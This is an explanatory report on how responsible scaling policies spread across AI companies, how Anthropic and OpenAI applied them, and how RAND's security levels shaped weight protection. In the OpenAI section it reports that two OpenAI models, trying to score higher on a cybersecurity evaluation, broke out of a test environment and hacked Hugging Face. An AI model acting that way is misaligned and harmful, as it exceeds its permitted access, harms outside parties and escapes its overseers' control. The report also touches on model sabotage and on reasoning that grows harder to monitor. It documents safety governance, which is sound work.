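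OpenAI also promised more outside checking than Anthropic did, with independent auditors reproducing test results or reviewing the methods. An internal advisory group would normally decide how often audits took place, and in one of the framework's example scenarios, an audit takes place only if the company can find qualified auditors. The company's leadership could act without the advisory group, and the group was to treat a pause as the last resort.

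Google DeepMind softened the proposal most. METR's central idea is to tie each particular ability to the protection it calls for. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and safeguards but left matching them to future work. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, invited readers to compare the framework with the other two companies' documents and with METR's list of components. The framework compares poorly, although a company that expects to revise its plan may be wise not to promise measures it hasn't worked out.

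### Borrowed from METR or from Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give METR more credit than Anthropic in their acknowledgements. When OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", it linked to METR's post and not to Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government together, and separately thanked METR for its expertise. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still linked to METR.

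OpenAI's wording, however, is closer to Anthropic's than to METR's. Anthropic had set out containment measures for the risks of "merely possessing" a model and deployment measures for the risks of "active use". OpenAI made the same division, with "containment measures" for possession and "deployment mitigations" for active use. Both companies also counted hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. METR's post contains neither the division nor the figure. OpenAI's staff could have arrived at one of these independently, but the two together suggest that someone consulted Anthropic's policy while drafting.

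The text of Google DeepMind's policy is less conclusive about its origins. Like Anthropic's, it combined a multiple of effective compute with a three-month interval, and it added a safety buffer of the same size, six times effective compute, so that a model would trigger a warning before it became dangerous. Google DeepMind may have copied these details from Anthropic, or both companies may have got them from METR, which had advised them both.

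### From three companies to twelve

In May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how they would keep the risks below those thresholds. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. When the companies signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, which METR described as expanding on the commitments' high-level objectives.

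Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR reports that by December 2025, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had joined the first three in publishing a framework. The other eight signatories had not published one, despite signing a promise with a deadline.

As the policies spread, they kept less of the original proposal. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven describe security for model weights. Fewer adopted the parts that could force a company to stop developing or deploying a model. Cohere has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI say when they would halt deployment, but not when they would halt development. Only seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, without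 which a developer can easily conclude that a model is below a threshold when it isn't. METR also counts vague promises the same as firm ones, so its counts probably overstate how much of the original proposal survived.

METR says that it introduced the concept behind all these documents. That is fair as a statement about where the format came from, but it doesn't tell us whom each company copied. The excerpts in METR's own comparison contain some clues:

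- Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its concerns. This is METR's term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Magic introduces its list with the words "Our current understanding suggests at least", and Anthropic's 2023 policy introduces its own list of risks with the same six words.
- Microsoft uses OpenAI's four risk levels, from low to critical. Its "medium" level for weapons refers to the ability of an "existing expert" to develop a "known CBRN threat" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), which is very close to OpenAI's 2023 definition.
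- Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", where Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels".

Magic seems to have drawn on both METR and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon seem more to have consulted the frameworks of their competitors or partners. METR may have influenced them too, through private advice or through the three earlier policies, but companies that published later had more existing policies to work from. The Seoul promise is also enough to explain why many of these companies wrote a policy at all.

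Amodei has claimed that Anthropic deserves some credit for the spread of responsible scaling policies. In the founders' conversation, he said that the three most prominent AI companies had such policies within a few months of Anthropic's. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, an online commentary on the video, gives Anthropic only "a little credit" for the spread. Both positions are hard to test, since a rival that copied Anthropic's wording might have written a policy even without Anthropic's example.

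### Other places the idea could have come from

Much of METR's proposal was already in circulation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results in decisions about training, deployment and security. The co-authors included Christiano and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same month, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed that leading developers should run dangerous capability evaluations. The survey also covered pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

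These publications are a serious rival explanation for Google DeepMind's framework in particular. Google DeepMind (2024) presented the framework as building on its own research into evaluating critical capabilities, and thanked Shevlane among others. The company could have written thresholds and a testing schedule from in-house work alone. The publications are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had been discussing the idea with Christiano since the previous year, if Amodei's account is right.

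Dangerous capability evaluations are older still. In the comments on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a former member of the team involved traced them to discussions in spring 2022 between Jade Leung and Beth Barnes, who were both at OpenAI. Barnes started what became METR that June. People who attribute the evaluations to the companies or to METR may therefore both be referring to Barnes's work, a few months apart.

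Governments also wanted policies of this kind. OpenAI described its framework as one way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, which the White House announced. The British government was promoting "responsible capability scaling" before its summit that November. Anthropic welcomed this support, and its submission on the subject, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, says it published its own policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. Government interest was partly connected to METR's work. METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and its footnote cited statements by the British technology secretary, a California state senator and Anthropic. If METR had already advised the officials, its idea reached the companies partly through government pressure.

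METR added a format in which a single company could say in advance which results would make it stop and what it would have to fix before starting again. The paper and the survey had been about what developers in general ought to do. Legislators later found the format useful too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a law New York enacted in December 2025 that will require large developers to publish such frameworks. All twelve companies had published theirs before either that law or California's similar one took effect, so legal duties in those states can't explain the documents, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged some of them.

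### How much METR changed

All three early adopters put METR's main components into policy, and two of them cited its post. That establishes the first two levels of adoption. There was little evidence of higher levels at this stage. Amodei said in November 2023 that several Anthropic teams had greatly increased hiring to prepare for ASL-3, which would be a change in procedure, but this was the company's own account. Anthropic classed its existing models as ASL-2, so the policy had not yet required it to give up anything.

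The evidence that METR influenced a company's policy is strongest for Anthropic. The company acknowledged METR's help in detail at the time, METR had run tests for the company, and the policy follows METR's structure. Whether METR was decisive is much less clear. Amodei already had some version of the idea, he was willing to spend months on it, and a government summit was approaching. Anthropic would probably have published a policy with thresholds within a year or so without METR. METR probably helped Anthropic publish the policy sooner and specify it better, especially on autonomous replication, where Anthropic sought out METR's expertise.

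METR's influence on Google DeepMind is well documented, but it is unclear whether the company would have adopted a similar policy anyway, since it had its own research and could by then consult other frameworks. The only evidence that METR influenced OpenAI is one link in a document whose language is closer to Anthropic's. METR was at most an indirect cause of the nine later companies' policies, with Magic as a possible exception.

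METR's largest effect may have come from not being a company. None of the other eleven developers calls its document a responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's term. OpenAI credited a nonprofit rather than a competitor, and Google DeepMind said it was following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. Amodei says he and Christiano expected this when they decided that the idea should come from a third party. This doesn't prove that rivals would have rejected a scheme from Anthropic, but METR plausibly helped the idea spread even where the wording came from elsewhere.

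## Responsible scaling policies: what happened when companies had to apply them

A responsible scaling policy costs a company little until one of its models comes near a threshold. That happened at Anthropic in May 2025 and at OpenAI in August 2026, and both companies responded with expensive safeguards. Between those dates, Anthropic also concluded that it could not by itself meet its requirements for more capable models, and it removed the promise to pause from its policy.

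### Anthropic's first threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the measures it had promised for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It had not shown that any of its models did so, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and it describes the decision as a precaution. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, but passing them does not prove that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to test whether one could. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

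The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest inside account of what the classifiers required. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, better than they would have without "something very much like the RSP". The improvement is limited to a few subjects, chiefly chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressed them to, and people across the company then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep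 them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Because the leadership had publicly declared the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could take part in decisions across the company that might have undermined it.

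Anthropic also wrote a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky found that writing it exposed the weakest points in the company's reasoning. Later, when someone proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky considers the effect on security more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, but much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's network. These limits slow the theft of large files such as a model's weights. He thinks they were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected dull, general security work that would help against many kinds of attack. He takes some of the blame because he had emphasised protecting weights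 himself.

Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time available, so Anthropic probably fell short of its policy under that reading. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without its most prominent new measure, the limits on data leaving the network.

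The next thresholds, which concerned more dangerous help with weapons and the automation of AI research, caused more trouble. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and staff generally understood that the safeguards would then have to withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

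This also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If staff declared a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

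### Karnofsky as a witness

Karnofsky helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies, went to work for the first company that adopted one, and then led the rewrite of its policy, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. He therefore has a stake in how the original policy is judged, since evidence that it worked would reflect well on his earlier efforts and evidence that it failed would justify the rewrite.

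His report of pressure to understate capabilities embarrasses his employer, which would normally make it very persuasive. But it is also one of his main arguments for removing the pause commitment, so he had a reason to make it. He gains little by doubting whether the jailbreak protection was worthwhile or by saying he had overemphasised the security of weights, so these more awkward admissions deserve more trust.

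The claim about jailbreaks is strong in another way, because it is specific about the tool, teams and decisions involved, and many colleagues could contradict it. Anthropic also credits the policy for its classifiers, but its announcement and Karnofsky's post came out of the same project, so they are not independent evidence. Other companies don't provide a clean comparison either. Anthropic reports that some have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, which may mean that its policy set an example or that any developer with such capable models would have built them.

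Even if Karnofsky is right, he is crediting Anthropic's policy and not METR's proposal, which probably just made that policy earlier and more specific.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons why it expected the old structure to fail at higher capability levels: tests left too much doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements by itself. On the last point, it cited RAND, which called the highest security level in its own report "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the new text with earlier versions.

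| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own commitment, mostly undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if theirs were weaker | Anthropic will strengthen its safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
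| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Public reporting | Model reports, plus a report on the ASL-3 safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic first separated what it would do alone from what it thought every frontier developer should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest. It will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained, Anthropic will publish details of the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. It had previously promised to make an affirmative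 case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and it now recommends that the industry make a similar "strong argument".

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to start "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of protecting information. Another is to develop a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic will grade its own progress in public, but the goals are not binding. Karnofsky prefers this approach because he thinks goals motivate staff best when they are ambitious and achievable. The old requirements came from an abstract judgement of what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to meet them.

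Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It has to estimate the overall risk from its models and explain why it decided to proceed, which it doesn't have to do in a model report. Risk Reports also cover models that only its staff use, if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic proceeds partly because its model adds little to the risk that competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must submit reports to outside review only in narrow circumstances.

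Anthropic also revised its list of risks. It added sabotage and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were not a formal category. It gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to see the risks it removed as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI held back a model because of a cyber threshold.

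### The exits in the earlier texts

METR's 2023 text included the exception for reckless competitors, so METR had never proposed an unconditional promise. Anthropic's first policy was stricter and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund trace how the company widened that exception in its second version, which let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

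Version 3.0 still goes beyond METR's exception. METR expected a company to keep its rule until the danger arrived and then justify breaking it. Anthropic removed the rule in advance, when Karnofsky did not believe that its models posed a high risk. METR also wanted a company that went ahead with a high-risk model to announce that its scaling was unsafe. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report that compares its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explains what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

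Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was a mistake. It depended on tests showing clearly when a model had become dangerous, early enough for a company to warn others. But Anthropic has long been unable to show whether the biological risk is low or high. He thinks a company that paused alone in that position would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also maintains that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. That is consistent with METR's exception but hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, under which developers were to stop building models they could not protect from theft.

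### The case for the rewrite, and the charge of a broken promise

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI but were giving their own views, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it on closer reading. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They also valued the new reporting on internal models, since no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they welcomed Anthropic's commitment to try to match any competitor with more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

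Williams and Freund were mainly concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and possibly regulators, while a report that admits a high risk and defends deployment will probably attract less. Other companies could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without copying its reports. Anthropic will set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Williams and Freund thought it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap without giving up much. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation.

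Karnofsky's own account suggests that a promise can be useful even if the company would eventually break it, contrary to what the argument from honesty assumes. The old policy produced better jailbreak protection while it still included the threat of a pause. Karnofsky replies that most of the pressure came from having a public goal that leadership supported and that would be embarrassing to miss. There is some evidence for this, since the same threat applied to the ASL-3 safeguards and the higher levels, but staff worked urgently only on the ones they thought they could reach. The threat was therefore not enough by itself. Whether the public goals will work as well without it depends on what Anthropic does when it is about to miss one.

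Critics made a simpler complaint, that Anthropic had broken its word. The old policy was, in its own words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the policy was binding, although he points out that the company could always revise it. One reader replied that he had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation.

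The critics have the better case about Anthropic's 2023 policy. Its only exception was for something like imminent global catastrophe, so people who read it as close to binding were right. By the second version, the promise depended on what competitors did, but Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it was firm.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

In July 2026 two OpenAI models trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause followed an accident, not a test result under the company's Preparedness Framework.

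OpenAI applied the framework days later, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026), a model is critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. Such a model could do harm before any customer used it. A critical rating therefore requires safeguards during development as well as before release, as *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean commentary on OpenAI's announcement of the same name, explains.

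OpenAI kept testing Astra but paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. The company also began to monitor all use of the model and tightened its test environments. It delayed Astra's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

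On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first time it had called any model critical. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI released the model that week, about a month after the pause. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) describes a release to selected organisations for defensive purposes, with the more advanced functions to follow in stages.

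This is close to what METR had in mind in 2023. OpenAI had defined a dangerous ability beforehand, found signs of it, held back the work it could not protect, added safeguards and then continued. In February Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A partial pause of about a month may be too small to prove him wrong, but it was a real sacrifice for OpenAI.

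The framework was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, presents the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results together as reasons for stronger safeguards. After a public break-in by its own models, OpenAI might well have slowed a model that was better at hacking even without a framework. But the framework gave the company an existing threshold to apply and made it harder to treat Astra as an ordinary release.

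Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI decided for itself when the paused work could resume, and it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. One of its August measures was to expand monitoring of its models' written reasoning. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's documentation for Astra described a substantial decline in how well that reasoning could be monitored.

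### Anthropic's delay without a rule

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

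Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed the promise that might have required such a pause. Amodei described the new measures as voluntary steps that he hoped to formalise over time. The company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for its next models, but it had not published in advance what the standard was or how anyone would know whether the company had met it. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training. Another thought the pause was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

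The delay probably bought little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expected more from a second measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It estimated that if Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly took over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace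 the frontier*, was unimpressed by the 14 days and compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

These estimates cover only the speed of AI progress and leave out any benefit from better security or alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal by January, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Outsiders would need to see the improvements to judge whether it was.

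Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record mixed: the company sometimes made such sacrifices, sometimes failed to, and sometimes had little choice. A rule would make such decisions easier to predict. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

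### How far the idea changed decisions

At Anthropic, the idea reached the third level of adoption, procedure, with the ASL-3 safeguards. Staff have run and revised the classifiers since May 2025, and the policy determined who had to approve exceptions. The idea also reached the fourth level to a limited extent, because Anthropic accepted computing costs, customer complaints and heavy demands on employees' time. None of this required Anthropic to give up a frontier model, and when the next set of requirements might have forced it to, the company changed them. The 2026 delay was also a costly decision, but Anthropic made it outside the policy, so it is weak evidence of the policy's influence.

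OpenAI provides better evidence for the fourth level because it delayed a major model after it approached a published threshold. But METR deserves less of the credit there, because the clearest trace of METR in OpenAI's original framework was a single link, and the Hugging Face breach had already given OpenAI a reason to slow down.

The case for the fifth level, reduced risk, depends mainly on resistance to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky's claim that this resistance improved is plausible, and skilled testers could check it by measuring how long they need to get past the classifiers. The size of the benefit is harder to establish, because Anthropic still does not know how much its models would help someone trying to build such a weapon.

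## RAND's security levels for protecting model weights

Under METR's proposal, a company could keep developing a dangerous model only if it could prevent the model's theft, but METR did not say how to measure that ability. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offered a scale of five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger kind of attacker than the last. Companies now refer to these levels by number, which makes RAND's influence easier to trace than most, though it is much harder to find out whether a company has reached the level it names.

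### Why theft matters

A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, and they contain the result of everything the developer spent on data, computing power and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running it cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

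Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. RAND knew of one leading model that had already leaked permanently, and possibly a second. It cited news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Very few people need to be able to copy them, and it is hard to move terabytes out of a company unnoticed. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, however, and an engineer can memorize it.

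### How RAND built the scale

Five of the report's six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was at Pattern Labs and is now chief executive of Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and four former employees of such companies. These people knew what was practical, but their involvement makes the report less of an outside proposal than it appears. RAND thanked Christiano and Karnofsky, who had both helped devise responsible scaling policies, and Vijay Bolina, who contributed to Google DeepMind's first framework. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote an interim version in 2023. He and Christiano were among the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

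The team sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff. Experts helped score each method's feasibility for each category from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if intelligence agencies could realistically carry out an attack but criminal gangs could not, the defence first appears at level 4. Eight of the methods were infeasible for the three weaker categories but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

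| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
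| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, particularly for a company that also wanted to serve customers over the internet.

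The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore much less certain than the lower ones, and most later debate has been about level 4.

### The levels in company frameworks

Google DeepMind used the scale before RAND had finished it. Its first framework, published in May 2024, set out the company's own security levels from 0 to 4 and gave approximate RAND equivalents for the top four, citing the interim paper. The top level relied on confidential computing (hardware that protects data even while a program is using it). Google DeepMind equated that level with RAND's level 5, but RAND's final report placed confidential computing at level 4.

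By February 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced its own security levels with RAND's. For its capability thresholds, it recommended security "generally aligned with" given RAND levels. Anthropic named RAND's level 4 at two thresholds in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026.

| What the model can do | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
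|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with little training or few resources make chemical or biological weapons | Level 2 | Level 2+ | No RAND level; Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | Level 2 | Level 2+ | No threshold |
| Help expert teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Level 4, recommended for the industry |
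| Greatly accelerate AI research | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4, recommended for the industry |
| Fully automate AI research | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Level 4, recommended for the industry |

Google DeepMind created "Level 2+" by extending RAND's level 2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. RAND had assigned those attackers to level 3. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be good at stealing models, and that stronger security against the theft of cyber-capable models would hold back innovation too much.

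Anthropic's earlier wording resembles RAND's, but the direction of influence is less clear. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL-2 standard calls for a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND's level 2 describes one that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts". Anthropic wanted its ASL-3 security to stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, all of whom are also in RAND's level 3. But Anthropic had already distinguished between state and non-state thieves in its 2023 policy, and RAND wrote that its levels "align with existing voluntary policies". RAND seems to have taken the general approach from the companies, then influenced them in turn by adding numbers and detailed measures.

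METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows further signs of RAND's influence. Magic says it bases its security measures on RAND's recommendations. Microsoft defines defence in depth as "multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some controls fail", which matches RAND's definition word for word, though the passage does not mention RAND. Both may have used an older security text, but Microsoft also plans "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" for its most dangerous models. The same phrase, apart from a comma, appears in Google DeepMind's first framework, at a level that Google DeepMind considered roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Microsoft probably took some of RAND's ideas from Google DeepMind.

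A company's numbered security levels may not match RAND's. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has four levels, and its level 2 is meant to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored organisations, a much higher standard than RAND's level 2. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon describe their security in their own terms in the passages METR quotes.

### How level 4 became a recommendation

In May 2025 Anthropic said it would need at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights, before it had a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It expected to need the same for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had not yet specified the measures, but Williams and Freund treat ASL-4 security as equivalent to RAND's level 4. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), level 4 appears only among the recommendations for the whole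 industry. Anthropic kept this separate section of recommendations in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused to improve its security while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier, writing that the whole field must adopt level 4 and that its recommendations would otherwise have "limited social utility".

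Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they argue that the change weakens Anthropic's future security commitments because the company now starts from a lower standard.

The argument about competitors is also weaker for theft than for some other risks. A thief wants the best model available, so good security at the leading company is valuable even if its rivals are careless. It becomes much less valuable once several companies have similar models. Anthropic's promise to strengthen its safeguards if it has a clear lead partly reflects this, but outsiders would struggle to tell when the promise applied.

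RAND's report supports only part of Anthropic's case. RAND called level 5 impossible, but not level 4, which it warned would require significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience. Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic could not stop state-backed thieves in time without something like a pause, but that is a claim about how much Anthropic can sacrifice in a race, not about what is technically possible.

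Level 4 may also be too low to meet Anthropic's recommendation for models that reach the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says developers should argue that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by "top-tier states" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed level 4 to stop such states' standard operations, but a model that could automate AI research might well be a top-priority target, which would call for level 5.

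### What it means to claim a level

A company that writes "level 3" in its framework may be using the level only as a guide. Google DeepMind says it follows RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures. In support, it quotes RAND, which described the lists as informational and "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". This approach is reasonable for a company whose systems differ from RAND's examples, but it leaves outsiders without a checklist.

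Google DeepMind can also go ahead without the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. Two companies could in principle each justify weak security by pointing to the other's.

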